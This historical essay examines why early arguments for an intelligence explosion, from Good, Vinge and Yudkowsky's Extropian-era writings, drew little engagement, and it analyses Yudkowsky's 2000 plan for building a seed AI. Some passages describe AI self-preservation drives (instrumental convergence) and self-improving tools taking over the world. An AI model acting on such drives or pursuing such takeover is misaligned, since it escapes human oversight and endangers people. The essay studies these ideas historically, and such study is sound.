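Taking a claim seriously involves four steps: noticing it, answering it, accepting it and acting on it. A person can stop at any of them. Answering a claim means responding to the reasons given for it, so an economist who spends two pages explaining why a claim is false has taken it more seriously than someone who nods politely and changes the subject.

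Different people stopped at each of these steps in responding to Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. Few academics noticed it in 1965, even though Good was an eminent academic himself. David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, wrote in *The Singularity* (2010) that Good's article was "largely unappreciated at the time". Chalmers first heard the word "singularity" in this sense in 1997, but he didn't think further about the idea until he was invited to speak at the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York. Hanson answered the argument in 1998 and did not accept it. Vinge accepted most of it, but he thought nobody could stop superhuman machines from arriving, which left him little to act on.

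Obscurity can explain why people did not notice the argument about self-improving AI, but not why those who had read about the Extropians, or had sat through an afternoon event at Stanford on spiritual robots, did not reply to it.

### Cryonics, science fiction and the language of religion

People who heard the argument through the Extropians also heard about the group's other interests and its politics. The version of McClellan's article in the Ottawa Citizen (1995) asked readers whether they had signed up to put their brains on ice. *The Politics of Transhumanism* (Hughes, 2002) traced the movement to an affluent, white, male, American internet culture and described its usual politics as a militant form of that culture's libertarianism. Readers who disliked any of this had a reason to stop before they reached the argument about AI.

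Some members knew that the community looked strange to outsiders. In June 2001, when the mailing list was discussing criticisms by the science fiction writer Norman Spinrad, one subscriber agreed with him and told the others they were in denial if they could not see that they looked "odd, cult like and even new agey to outsiders". Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher on the list, replied that he had often made the same point and got a mixed reception. Yudkowsky's reply, *Re: Norman Spinrad on THE SPIKE*, quotes both remarks.

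The comparison with religion was the most damaging because it fitted well. Singularitarians expected a superhuman being, the end of ordinary history and perhaps an escape from the body. In 2007 a sympathiser calling himself "Utilitarian" set out this charge, along with nine others, in a comment on the blog of Dale Carrico, a persistent critic of transhumanism. He accepted the resemblance but denied that it settled whether the Singularitarians were right. People take homeopathic remedies and antibiotics for much the same reason, he pointed out, but only antibiotics work. A subscriber to the Extropians list had argued similarly in January 2002, in *Re: The Politics of Transhumanism*, that humans told stories about flying long before they could fly, and that these stories were no evidence against the possibility of aeroplanes.

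This is logically sound, but it would require an outsider to study every odd group's beliefs in depth before rejecting any of them. Another commenter on Carrico's blog made this point. Utilitarian had said that the most useful thing now was to get people smarter than Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky to examine the problem. The other commenter replied that one might as well ask people smarter than Tom Cruise to examine the Scientologists' case against psychiatry, and that the really smart people probably had better things to do. He also said, from memory, that an SL4 subscriber had in 2004 reproached himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to program an AI, and that nobody on the list seemed to find this strange.

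The science journalist John Horgan's 2008 interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky shows how people can respond to an association instead of an argument. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan writes that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. In fact, Yudkowsky and Kurzweil disagreed about when and how superhuman AI would come, and whether it would turn out well without special effort. Horgan had called the Singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from war and climate change.

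So the image probably did discourage people from answering, but it is a weaker explanation for why those who did answer were unconvinced. Joy's essay did not discuss freezing brains, and it drew serious replies from prominent people, nearly all of whom rejected what he proposed.

### Authors without degrees, papers or programs

Yudkowsky was twenty-one at the start of 2001. He had not attended college, published a peer-reviewed paper or built a working AI. Even Horgan, who rather liked him, told readers that his writings "exude the arrogance of the autodidact". A professor choosing which unsolicited theories to read would have ranked his near the bottom.

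Chalmers's article is close to a test of this explanation. He was a well-known professor, he published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and he said openly that others had discussed his main themes many times before, especially outside universities. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, he thanked people for 26 contributions, twice the number of people who commented in Hanson's 1998 discussion.

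It is a messy experiment, though. The 26 pieces formed a symposium on his article, which is a good way to get academics to write, and twelve years had passed since Hanson's discussion. Chalmers had also changed the argument. He defined AI as a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as one as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse. Then he argued:

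1. People will build AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within centuries too, loosely speaking.

Chalmers allows that any of these steps could be interrupted by "defeaters", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them. A critic can say which premise he denies, and Chalmers can then ask what else the critic has to deny. Rejecting the first premise, for example, might require holding that the brain is not a machine, or that nobody will ever be able to copy what it does. The participants in 1998 had argued for two weeks without agreeing on a definition, so the clearer writing, rather than the job title, may explain some of the difference in response.

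Credentials may have been close to necessary for a hearing, but they were clearly not enough. Not all the earlier authors were amateurs. Good and Moravec had distinguished careers, and by 2007 Utilitarian could point out that Bostrom had published in respectable journals and with Oxford University Press. Chalmers lists Bostrom, Hanson, Hofstadter and Moravec as academics who had discussed the subject before him, but still concludes that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly not engaged with it. He suggests that its "highly speculative flavor" put them off.

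### The dates

Many of the predictions were for dates that the audience would live to see.

| Who, and when | What they predicted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| Yudkowsky, 1996 | The Singularity | By 2021 |
| Yudkowsky, January 2000 | The Singularity, as a target | 2005–2010 |
| Yudkowsky, October 2001 | The Singularity, as an estimate | Most likely 2008–2010 |
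| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | By 2030 |

Yudkowsky gave the 2001 estimate in *Re: Posthuman Politics*. He described a probability curve that peaked in 2008–2010 and fell below 5 per cent at 2005 and 2020. He assumed that the world would go on more or less as usual, without a nuclear war or a crusade against thinking machines, and that there would be a Singularity Institute.

He didn't say what the 5 per cent measured. If it was the chance of a Singularity in a single year, then each of the fourteen years from 2006 to 2019 had a chance of at least 5 per cent, which makes at least

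$$14 \times 5\% = 70\%$$

for the period as a whole. If it was the total chance of a Singularity before 2005, and again of one after 2020, the period gets at least 90 per cent. On either reading he thought it much more likely than not that the Singularity would have happened by 2020, and it had not.

This was a bad forecast, but its failure cannot explain why anyone ignored the group in 2001, because it could not fail before 2010. In 2001, the nearness of the dates could put people off. A computer scientist who believed that human-level AI was a century away would hear "2008" and conclude that the speaker did not know the field. Good's date had also just passed. The failed forecasts hurt the group later, among people who had kept listening. By 2007 even Utilitarian conceded that Goertzel and another AI entrepreneur, Peter Voss, had been "visibly miscalibrated for years".

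A wrong date is evidence against the method that produced it. The 1996 prediction relied on extrapolating the growth of computing power, and Yudkowsky later marked the essay obsolete and dropped that argument. But the claim about what happens once a machine can improve itself does not depend on the date. Chalmers kept that claim while allowing centuries for AI to arrive, where others had predicted decades.

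In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. In 2026 four scholars at the University of California San Diego, whose work Johnson describes for the university, argued in *Nature* that it had already arrived. If they are right, it arrived at least fourteen years earlier than he thought likely, and within Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, which must have looked reckless to many of its first readers.

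### Researchers who avoided the words "artificial intelligence"

AI researchers were best placed to answer the argument, but they had a particular reason to avoid it. Their field had made grand promises before, and had lost funding and credibility when it failed to keep them.

In the early 1980s companies rushed to buy expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. One of them saved the Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million over six years. By 1985 businesses were spending more than a billion dollars a year on AI, and Japan's government had set aside $850 million for computers that would converse, translate and reason like people. But the programs proved expensive to maintain, could not learn, and made grotesque mistakes when given unusual inputs. The market for the specialized computers that ran them collapsed in 1987, the American military's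 research agency cut its AI funding deeply, and the Japanese project ended in the early 1990s without reaching its goals. Researchers call such a downturn an "AI winter".

AI's reputation for failed promises lasted into the 2000s. John Markoff reported in the New York Times in October 2005 that, at the field's low point, some computer scientists and software engineers had avoided the term "artificial intelligence" for fear of being taken for wild-eyed dreamers. His article was about the field's recovery. Five robot vehicles had just driven a 132-mile course through the Nevada desert, and researchers were talking of an "AI spring". Even so, he described AI as a field that had "overpromised and underdelivered" for decades.

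On the day Markoff's article appeared, a subscriber to the Extropians' mailing list pasted much of it into a message titled *Re: Any progress towards AI at all?*. He was replying to Yudkowsky, who had just written that his own work was only getting started and that most of the problems he cared about could not be solved in current formal frameworks, even with unlimited computing power. The article made an unkind but fair contrast with respectable researchers, who had self-driving cars and talked about preventing road accidents. Those researchers had worked for twenty years to move away from the kind of talk found on the mailing list.

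Artificial intelligence research was slow to recover from its earlier disappointments. MIT News (2009) reported that the field seemed to many researchers to have been "wandering in the wilderness" for much of its fifty years, having traded hugely ambitious goals for modest results. Sceptics outside the field distrusted anyone who made new promises, because earlier ones had been broken. In *A.I. Gone Awry*, a 2006 article for the magazine Skeptic, the computer scientist Peter Kassan called the pursuit of artificial intelligence a futile quest.

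Professional pressure explains well why researchers stayed silent, but not what they thought of the argument. A researcher who said nothing because he feared for his grant may have found the argument absurd or plausible, or may never have thought about it. The pressure can't have been overwhelming, since Moravec and Minsky said far stranger things in public than "artificial intelligence" and kept their posts.

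### Nothing to test the arguments on

The people who weren't convinced may have had good reasons. The argument depended on how much each improvement a machine made to itself would help with the next, and nobody knew. Yudkowsky himself later gave the clearest account of this. When Horgan asked him why it was wrong to call the Singularity escapist, he replied that one cannot "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not machines can improve themselves.

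Suppose that an AI makes itself better by some amount δ, and that this makes it clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ, then another of size k²δ, and so on. The total is

$$\delta\,(1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots)$$

If k stays at 0.5, the improvements shrink toward zero and their total never exceeds 2δ. If k stays at 1.1, the improvements keep growing, and the tenth after the first is about 2.6 times as large as the first. An intelligence explosion requires k to stay above 1 for long enough to get from a machine at our level to one far beyond us.

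In 2001 nobody could measure k, because no program could do AI research, so people argued from analogies. In 1998 Hanson had pointed to schooling and chip design, where each gain is harder than the last. Yudkowsky later pointed to computer chess, where programs kept improving past the best humans without diminishing returns, and to human evolution, which produced much better minds without exponentially bigger brains. An AI researcher could reasonably conclude that these analogies did not settle the matter. As late as 2010 Chalmers, who was sympathetic, thought that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms for human-level AI.

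The computer scientist Scott Aaronson defended the earlier doubters after a program had learned to beat every human at Go without studying any human games. A decade before, he observed, it was far from obvious that known methods would work so well on so many problems with just faster computers and more data. He thought that honesty now required people to change their minds, and said that many, though not all, of the AI researchers he trusted most had moved towards "maybe we should start worrying".

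Aaronson describes researchers who changed their opinion when the evidence changed, which is some evidence that their earlier doubts were honest. If fear of embarrassment had mainly held them back, we would expect them to have been worried all along and finally said so. However, his sample is his friends, and people do not always remember accurately what they used to think.

Doubt is a good reason not to accept a claim, but whether it is also a good reason not to answer the claim depends on what is at stake. Chalmers argued that even a small chance of an intelligence explosion makes it worth thinking about what forms one might take and whether anyone can influence the outcome. The hostile commenter on Carrico's blog argued, in effect, that this reasoning leads to fanaticism, because a large enough imagined disaster can justify anything, however dubious the forecast. When Utilitarian asked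 him for a number, he gave "a fat zero", but only for one scenario, in which an enthusiast accidentally creates a superhuman AI over the Christmas holidays.

Utilitarian agreed with him about Christmas. He gave better odds to a serious non-profit project, and to the chance of published research making later corporate or military projects safer. Someone very doubtful about seed AI in 2007 could still accept this modest claim, but the idea of an amateur ending the world from his bedroom was easier to remember and much easier to dismiss.

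### "We need critics"

The community's own attitude to criticism also mattered. On 28 February 2001, More forwarded an article to the Extropians list from the libertarian magazine Reason about a gathering of about 1,500 opponents of new technology. The thread that followed was titled "ENTROPIAN ALERT! Another warning for us to organize".

Hal Finney, a programmer and long-standing subscriber, was pleased. For years, he wrote, the Extropians had described their ideas to "a disbelieving world", and now they had opponents who agreed that biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI could reshape everything, but hated the prospect. He thought that "opposition is better than apathy" and wanted a global conversation to start as early as possible.

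Charlie Stross, a British science fiction writer, suggested that the group needed critics. Yudkowsky answered that one subscriber, Samantha Atkins, was a useful critic and "these people are not". He thought critics needed some native intelligence and some tolerance for strange futures to ask tough, creative questions instead of "just panicking over the basics".

He was dismissing the anti-technology activists, not AI researchers, who hardly came into the discussion, and his view had some merit. Sandberg agreed that the activists were the wrong critics, though not because they were stupid. He wanted opponents who would force the Extropians to find better arguments. The activists, he wrote, disagreed on basic values and would do better by frightening politicians than by debating, as they had with genetic engineering in Europe.

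The next day Yudkowsky went further and wrote that there comes a point where "you've gone so far beyond the critics" that you are more likely than they are to find the flaws in your own ideology. A week later Greg Burch, a lawyer and the vice-president of the Extropy Institute, quoted this and replied that it might be true, but that nobody could distinguish it from the sense of invincibility that paranoids and religious fundamentalists feel. Burch recommended keeping a chain of reasoning that led back to what ordinary people believe, and checking it regularly.

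This was good advice, because no outsider could check Yudkowsky's position. He stated the difficulty openly in August 2001, in *Re: Committee on Un-Extropian Activities*. He wrote that discussions advance thanks to a hundred critics who are smart but wrong, and above all thanks to the one who is smart and right. To find that one, he argued, a list must be willing to get rid of ten thousand others, first by asking them politely to stop posting and then by force. Lee Corbin, another subscriber, remarked that it would be nice to have an objective way to avoid overestimating our own abilities. Yudkowsky replied that you only have to be more objective than the critics, and that you need not prove it to them.

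Anyone who has tried to hold a serious conversation on an open mailing list will have some sympathy with him. He also named Mitchell Porter as someone who had out-thought him twice on major issues, so he did not believe he was always right. But using your own judgement to choose your critics is least reliable when that judgement is wrong. He could easily have counted a specialist who disagreed with him about the basics among the ten thousand.

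Some members worried about how all this looked. In March Harvey Newstrom warned that if a sudden controversy got them labelled "a weird cult", the label would follow them forever. Yudkowsky expected people to call them uncritical cheerleaders whatever they did. In June he granted that mainstream respect would be a useful subgoal, but he did not want it to distract from the work, since success would "erase the 'mainstream' as we know it" anyway. In September Atkins advised another subscriber, J. R. Molloy, to take a different approach with the public because, he said, most people do not want to hear that consciousness and free will are useless hypotheses. Yudkowsky objected in *Re: practical extropy*, asking what had happened to following the truth wherever it leads.

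The list wasn't a sect, since its vice-president could compare a prominent member to a fundamentalist and carry on as before. Yudkowsky said it would be easier to get the whole population of Japan into matching outfits than to get three Extropians to agree on a definition of uploading. But members mostly disagreed with each other. The group lacked expert criticism because outsiders were indifferent, and its impatience with outsiders made it less likely to notice this.

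### Ignorance or disagreement?

People who believe in a neglected argument like to think that others would agree if only they knew it properly. Nobody surveyed AI researchers on this in 2001, but Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, put the question to their successors. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. They rated how well they knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated". Each then read one of four short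 passages, assigned at random, and rated the statements again.

Many did not know the terms. Instrumental convergence is the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21 per cent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 per cent had at most heard of it. (Field's abstract mistakenly gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of it at all.) Only 8 per cent knew coherent extrapolated volition well or fairly well. This was Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed.

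People who knew more also tended to worry more. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The evidence for that is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which means that differences in familiarity account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Even this may not mean that knowledge causes worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, mostly from a fellowship that Field had belonged to, who knew the terms and were worried about the risks.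 Ten such people in a sample of 111 can produce a weak correlation even if knowledge makes no difference to anyone else.

The random assignment of passages was a better test, because what people read did not depend on what they already believed. One passage came from Joy's essay, and another was an ordinary news story that did not mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to show that the reading had any effect. However, the passages took less than five minutes to read, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about twenty-two per passage. The result does not rule out that an argument that takes an hour to explain could convince people.

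People can also accept an idea without knowing the term for it. Few respondents knew what instrumental convergence was, but 51 per cent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs, which is much the same idea. And 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent thought such risks were overstated, so some people must have agreed with both statements. They had noticed the claim and accepted part of it, often without having read the people who developed it.

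## Addressing a chosen few: the communication plan of 2000

The early AI-risk community was obscure partly because it could not find the audience it looked for, and partly because it avoided having one. Around 2000, its most active member wrote down whom he wanted to reach and whom he preferred not to reach.

The Extropians' mailing list was fairly closed at first. In June 1999 Harvey Newstrom told Yudkowsky that only paying members could once join it, that they had no right to copy posts to anyone else, and that nobody had archived the early discussions. Yudkowsky was appalled, and in *Re: Nextropians* he compared the loss, largely in capital letters, to the burning of the Library of Alexandria.

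Two months earlier, however, Yudkowsky had set similar rules for his own Singularitarians list. He asked members to treat posts as semi-confidential, neither quoting them nor discussing their ideas with friends, unless they carried the word "public". He also expected to relax his standards enough to admit "any random millionaire" who might be interested, because the community had plenty of intelligent people but little money.

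### The scale of future shock

"Future shock" is the writer Alvin Toffler's term for the distress people feel at too much change in too short a time. Yudkowsky's scale sorts people by how much imagined technology they can consider without becoming frightened, impressed or blindly enthusiastic. The website Nanotechnology Now gives examples for each level:

| Shock level | What a person at this level can consider calmly |
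|---|---|
| SL0 | Modern technology and the present-day world |
| SL1 | Virtual reality, an economy based on e-commerce |
| SL2 | Interstellar travel, medical immortality, genetic engineering |
| SL3 | Nanotechnology, AI equal to a human |
| SL4 | The Singularity |

Excitement counts as shock just as fear does. Yudkowsky joked that New Agers belonged at about minus three, since pyramids could still impress them. According to a notice on the Foresight Institute's website, *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels*, readers have probably found their own level when the lower ones seem boring and the higher ones look flaky. The notice also recommended the scale as a tool of "memetic engineering", the deliberate spreading of ideas, and suggested that careful wording could move people up it.

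In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) advised avoiding jumps of more than two levels where possible. Someone at SL2 could therefore hear a vivid description of SL4. He thought an introductory article for people at SL1 or SL2 should mention nanotechnology and AI, but not "Powers", his word for godlike superintelligences, or the positive feedback by which a smarter machine builds a still smarter one. But that feedback was the community's most distinctive argument, so readers of such an article would learn that intelligent machines were coming without learning why some people expected them to change everything so fast. Yudkowsky made an exception for writers in a hurry, who could ask what happens to the doubling of computer speed once computers do the research.

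The rule also failed for the largest audience, the general public at SL0. Under it, people at that level could hear about SL2 at most, but Yudkowsky thought that nobody could say much about the Singularity below SL3. He accepted that the public would eventually have to jump three levels.

A deeper problem is that people used the scale to rank how right someone was, as well as how calm. The blog post *Shock Levels are Point Estimates* explains why well-informed people might seem to sit higher on it. Suppose that an ignorant forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance each to nanotechnology, faster-than-light travel, psychic powers and perpetual motion. A better-informed forecaster gives them 70, 8, 1 and 1 per cent. Each of them expects the same number of new technologies on average:

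$$4 \times 0.20 = 0.80 \qquad 0.70 + 0.08 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.80$$

But if both have to describe the most likely future, the ignorant forecaster predicts none of the four and the informed one predicts nanotechnology. The informed one looks more daring, although both expect the same amount of change.

Commenters objected that the scale had never measured belief. One compared it to losing some fear of heights by standing at the edge of a cliff every day for a month. Another, a former Singularitarian, said he was happy to discuss any scenario, however wild, without believing it would happen.

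Yudkowsky's scale did not account for that former Singularitarian, or for Hanson, who had discussed the intelligence explosion calmly in 1998 and thought the argument was weak. A writer who sorts readers by shock level is likely to mistake their doubts for alarm and soften the wording when they want a better argument.

### Who should hear what

Yudkowsky (2000) announced the Plan to the Extropians on New Year's Day in *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*. It was a single file of 403 kilobytes, about the length of a novel. He wanted to build a seed AI by 2010, before nanotechnological weapons arrived, with the help of volunteers and a new software industry. Communication had to find supporters and avoid creating opponents, as no group was directly opposing the project yet.

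He named many audiences, and wanted something different from each.

| Audience | What they should hear | What he needed from them |
|---|---|---|
| Internet tycoons | The full message | Money |
| Programmers, especially those who write free software | The full message | Work and ideas |
| Science fiction fans, readers of Wired | A milder message, apparently that the Singularity belonged to them too | Goodwill and recruits |
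| Company executives | That AI would make software cheaper | Customers who did not object |
| Owners of supercomputers | Enough to believe in it, or else very little | Computing time |
| Politicians, television and most of the public | Preferably nothing, at least early on | No interference |

Academic AI researchers are missing from this list. Elsewhere in the Plan, Yudkowsky wrote that AI was still "crippled" by ideas from the 1950s and that the talent he needed was more likely to be in cognitive science or programming. He thought it might be worth letting academic AI researchers know what was going on, but he was not sure it would be "worth the controversy". So the AI specialists' indifference in early 2000 was not entirely their own doing, because the person with the most detailed plan had not decided whether to approach them.

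He estimated that at least a thousand people had to actually read an article to produce one helpful Singularitarian. An audience already at SL2 or SL3 might produce ten times as many. At that higher rate, the 500 people who followed the Extropians' list in 1995 would have produced about five helpers. He therefore wanted to start with publications that such people read: the technology site Slashdot, the cyberculture magazine Mondo 2000, and two science fiction magazines. Wired and celebrity spokesmen would come later, once there was a respectable institute to represent the cause.

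He did not plan to write to famous people directly because most of those he needed, he explained, had a "don't-call-us-we'll-call-you" policy. They would have to read about the Singularity and make contact themselves. He had tried the direct approach in November 1996, in *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning*. He told the man from Fortune that several Extropians had talked of introducing him to the group. Nobody had done so, he said, because "actually DOING something" was apparently foreign to them.

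The general public came last. Yudkowsky wanted to start preparing the public only when he had to, or when the institute could handle a public quarrel. Waiting too long would let others make the first impression, but if the project could reach the Singularity without ever becoming a public policy issue, he thought maybe it should.

He doubted that this would work. The safest path depended on nobody outside the technology enthusiasts hearing about the Singularity, believing in it or passing it on, and he called that "a pretty fragile situation". He thought that if his own group did not spread the idea, someone else would. He concluded that the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out was "somewhat moot", since everybody would find out eventually. That does not settle the question, because someone who finds out at the end has still had no say in what happens to them.

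Yudkowsky saw no point in toning down the advanced web pages, because opponents would accuse the group of plotting to end humanity whatever it admitted. His plan to avoid public attention was on a public website, where anyone, including senators, could have read it. He sought obscurity by choosing whom to invite, and kept few real secrets.

### Rich donors and nervous politicians

Yudkowsky's plans for the institute depended on how much money it could raise. The legal paperwork would cost up to $12,000. Between $100,000 and $1 million would pay for one or two projects, and about $10 million would pay for teams of developers, conventions and at least one paid evangelist. With $100 million to $1 billion, the institute "should definitely" reach the Singularity.

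Ordinary supporters could not supply sums like these. At the Extropy Institute's dues of $30 a year, raising $10 million would take

$$\frac{\$10{,}000{,}000}{\$30} \approx 333{,}000 \text{ members}$$

when the Extropians had about 360. Yudkowsky thought that even charities which ask for small donations get about 80 per cent of their funding from a few large donors. Foundations were richer, but they usually paid for a particular project. Investors would want to own the technology, and he did not expect them to warm to a business whose aim was "the end of the human condition". A wealthy individual could pay for whatever mattered most at the time. The main strategy was therefore to find at least one donor so rich that the institute need not worry about money, and eventually to become "the charity of choice for every technomillionaire".

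This was sensible, but it took much longer than he hoped. In 2004 the institute still took in less money than he had thought a first project would need. Max More said on Roots of Progress that the Extropians had started before Silicon Valley "gave millions" to organisations that grew out of their movement.

Yudkowsky wanted donors to fund the institute without controlling it. He dreaded a board of funders who had thought the Singularity sounded cool, but who lost their nerve when the AI was ready to run or insisted on last-minute rules for it. His first answer to who should decide how to program the AI was "Well, me, of course"; his more general answer was whoever knew most about it. He regarded this as an engineering question, and recognized that if it were a political one, people could ask who had given the engineers the power to decide humanity's fate. He thought that the engineers might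 make mistakes but that politics would lead to worse ones. To protect the engineers from their own board, he wanted to publish the institute's accounts and salaries, and to let staff leave with the source code and start again elsewhere.

He expected some people to dislike the Singularity because it offended their deepest moral principles, and others because they had picked up their reactions from *Star Trek*. Politicians might respond by withholding government funds or requiring disclosure. He thought a complete, enforceable ban in the United States was unlikely unless the Singularity became a major public issue, but he still recommended keeping copies of the work in several countries and being ready to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. The programmers might even have to work in secret, anonymously and with encryption. He had already dropped a plan to run the final program on computers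 across the internet, largely because it would have given regulators and protesters a tempting target.

Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to destroy the world, but he did not want politicians to slow it down. He gave several reasons in *The Singularitarian Principles* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Some enthusiasts feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, so if each side tried to suppress the other's preferred technology, they would only sabotage one another. A ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists. He did favour stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed, as with nuclear weapons. He also thought regulation would extend further than its proponents intended, and predicted that anyone who asked Congress for a "Nanotechnology Safety Act" would get a "Comprehensive Ultratechnology Regulation Bill" that covered AI as well.

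### The Ten Suggestions

On 2 January, Yudkowsky (2000) condensed his advice on talking to the public into ten commandments in mock-biblical English, *Memetics: The 10 Suggestions*. Several are ordinary good interview advice. He tells speakers to take their subject seriously, keep their sense of humour and share any strong emotions they feel about it. He also tells them to refuse to follow the script a hostile interviewer expects, and not to rail against superstition, because nobody changes completely on a stranger's say-so.

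The plan also covers what to offer first. The speaker should convey enough future shock for listeners to feel it, but not so much that they run "screaming into the night". The speaker should offer knowledge and an end to the suffering of the poor before immortality and wealth, because people have learned to find their own wish for the last two unacceptable. If someone objects that this is unnatural, the speaker should appeal to higher feelings, such as courage before the unknown or the holiness of watching a new mind being born.

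The last three commandments divide the message between print and the web. A 2,500-word article cannot cover the subject, so it should give web addresses. The "endless caveats" that scientists learn to include should go on the web pages, not in the article. Everything in the article must be true, and must still seem true to someone who later reads the whole story.

In the Plan, Yudkowsky called this test "invariance under the whole story" and gave an example. He expected superhuman AIs to rebuild the solar system molecule by molecule. A writer who shared that view would fail the test by describing a group of slightly enhanced humans helping with scientific advances, because readers would later discover that he had never believed it. But he could stay vague and let readers picture whatever help they could imagine. Yudkowsky thought readers who learned more would then blame their own imaginations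 and not feel deceived.

Some would, but others might feel tricked, because the writer knows they will picture something much milder than he does and is relying on it. Yudkowsky did set one firm limit. He thought a writer may let people grow fond of a wonderful future before they hear about the risks, but must not use that fondness to persuade them that there are no risks.

The rule about caveats had a drawback that he partly saw. He noted that scientists expect an author to mention every serious objection, and that newspapers have no room for them. But scientists read newspapers and magazines too. A researcher who came across the Singularity in a short article would see a confident claim with no mention of its weak points, and might never visit the website.

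### Would keeping quiet have worked?

Yudkowsky never set out the case for addressing only a chosen few as a formal argument, but it comes to this:

1. Organised opposition is the main threat to the project.
2. Publicity creates opposition.
3. A few well-chosen supporters are enough.
4. The project should therefore stay out of the public eye for as long as it can.

In the *Principles*, Yudkowsky called "future panic" the single greatest danger to everyone involved. Yet in the same section he mocked the enemies of technology, saying that their regulations, media campaigns and sabotage had never accomplished anything as far as he knew. Brown and Duguid pointed out that protesters and regulators had slowed both nuclear power and genetically modified food, which suggests that he had reason to worry about panic and should not have mocked these opponents. But those industries already had power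 stations and crops, while the seed AI project in January 2000 had no institute, staff or working program. Lack of money and the fact that nobody knew how to build a seed AI endangered the project much more than protesters did.

Yudkowsky believed that publicity creates opposition, but he also wrote that future shock strengthens any reaction, good or bad, so publicity should bring friends as well as enemies. Bill Joy's essay, published three months later, was close to a test of this. It reached a huge audience and made the most alarming case he could, but hardly any of the prominent people who replied wanted to restrict research. The 1,500 activists who gathered in early 2001 were real opponents, but they organised without the mailing lists having done anything to publicise the Singularity to them.

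The group also could not keep the secret because others were already writing about it publicly. *ONE HALF A MANIFESTO*, an essay on Edge by the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, observed that twenty years of books had gradually told the public what leading technologists believed, and that attention had "finally been drawn" to their belief that ultra-intelligent computers would bring about a cataclysm in our lifetimes. Lanier named Kurzweil's book, which had come out before Yudkowsky published his Plan.

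Yudkowsky also did not act as if he feared the newspapers. On 3 January 2000, in *Re: Congratulations Eliezer!*, he wrote that keeping the Singularity quiet "might prove a challenge" but should be possible with some superhuman guidance. Five weeks later, when a subscriber pointed out a newspaper article on the Singularity, he replied in *Re: Singularity in the newspapers* that it was a nice article and that "we need more of them".

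He had a better reason to be wary of publicity, which was that he expected it to attract "a lot of loonies". This fear was reasonable, because outsiders already compared the group to a cult. In the *Principles* he insisted that the Singularity was a natural event that people would cause with technology, and he asked members who also saw it as a religious event to keep fairly quiet about that.

The idea that a few supporters would suffice conflicts with the rest of the Plan. Yudkowsky wrote there that a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, and that he needed an industry like the World Wide Web's, which would be hard to hide. His answer, in effect, was that most of the industry's members need not share the goal. Companies would adopt the AI because it found bugs in their programs, and their improvements would help to build a seed AI whether or not they had heard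 of one, so the committed few would only have to guide the work. Once the institute existed, he decided that a private team might manage without the industry, which made the scheme depend even more on a small group.

Others doubted that small groups build such things at all. In 2007, on Carrico's blog Amor Mundi, the sympathiser "Utilitarian" listed the complaint that transhumanists underestimate how much major technologies come from large corporations, universities and governments. He conceded that this seemed correct but wanted to leave a wide margin for error.

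In *Fund UberTool?*, Hanson imagined an investor reading the business plan of a company that intends to develop tools that improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and get far enough ahead to take over the world. Tools help make other tools, and sometimes a set of them improves quickly together, but these bursts usually run out. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. Yudkowsky's Plan, which led from a better programming language to a self-improving compiler and then to a seed AI, was a similar proposal, and an investor who knew only the historical record would have turned it down.

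### Contemporaries who wanted to be heard

Yudkowsky did not set policy for everyone on the lists. John Smart, who had spent ten years in private education, was then writing full time about the Singularity and wanted to teach the general public about it. He had counted only one book on the coming Singularity, Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, and promised to put a second on his website by the summer of 2000.

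Hanson had trusted open argument, and published the comments from his 1998 debate so that readers could judge how well it had gone. Bostrom and Pearce had founded an association that anyone could join. Hal Finney wanted a worldwide conversation to begin early, which was nearly the opposite of Yudkowsky's advice to put off addressing the public for as long as he safely could.

All of these people remained fairly obscure too. Smart was trying to reach the public and Yudkowsky was mostly avoiding it, but in 2000 the public had hardly heard of either, so the choice to stay quiet can explain only a small part of the community's obscurity. It probably had more effect on which critics and allies the community lacked, because Yudkowsky had picked audiences that would be useful to a project he assumed was desirable.

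### If the aim is to prevent a disaster

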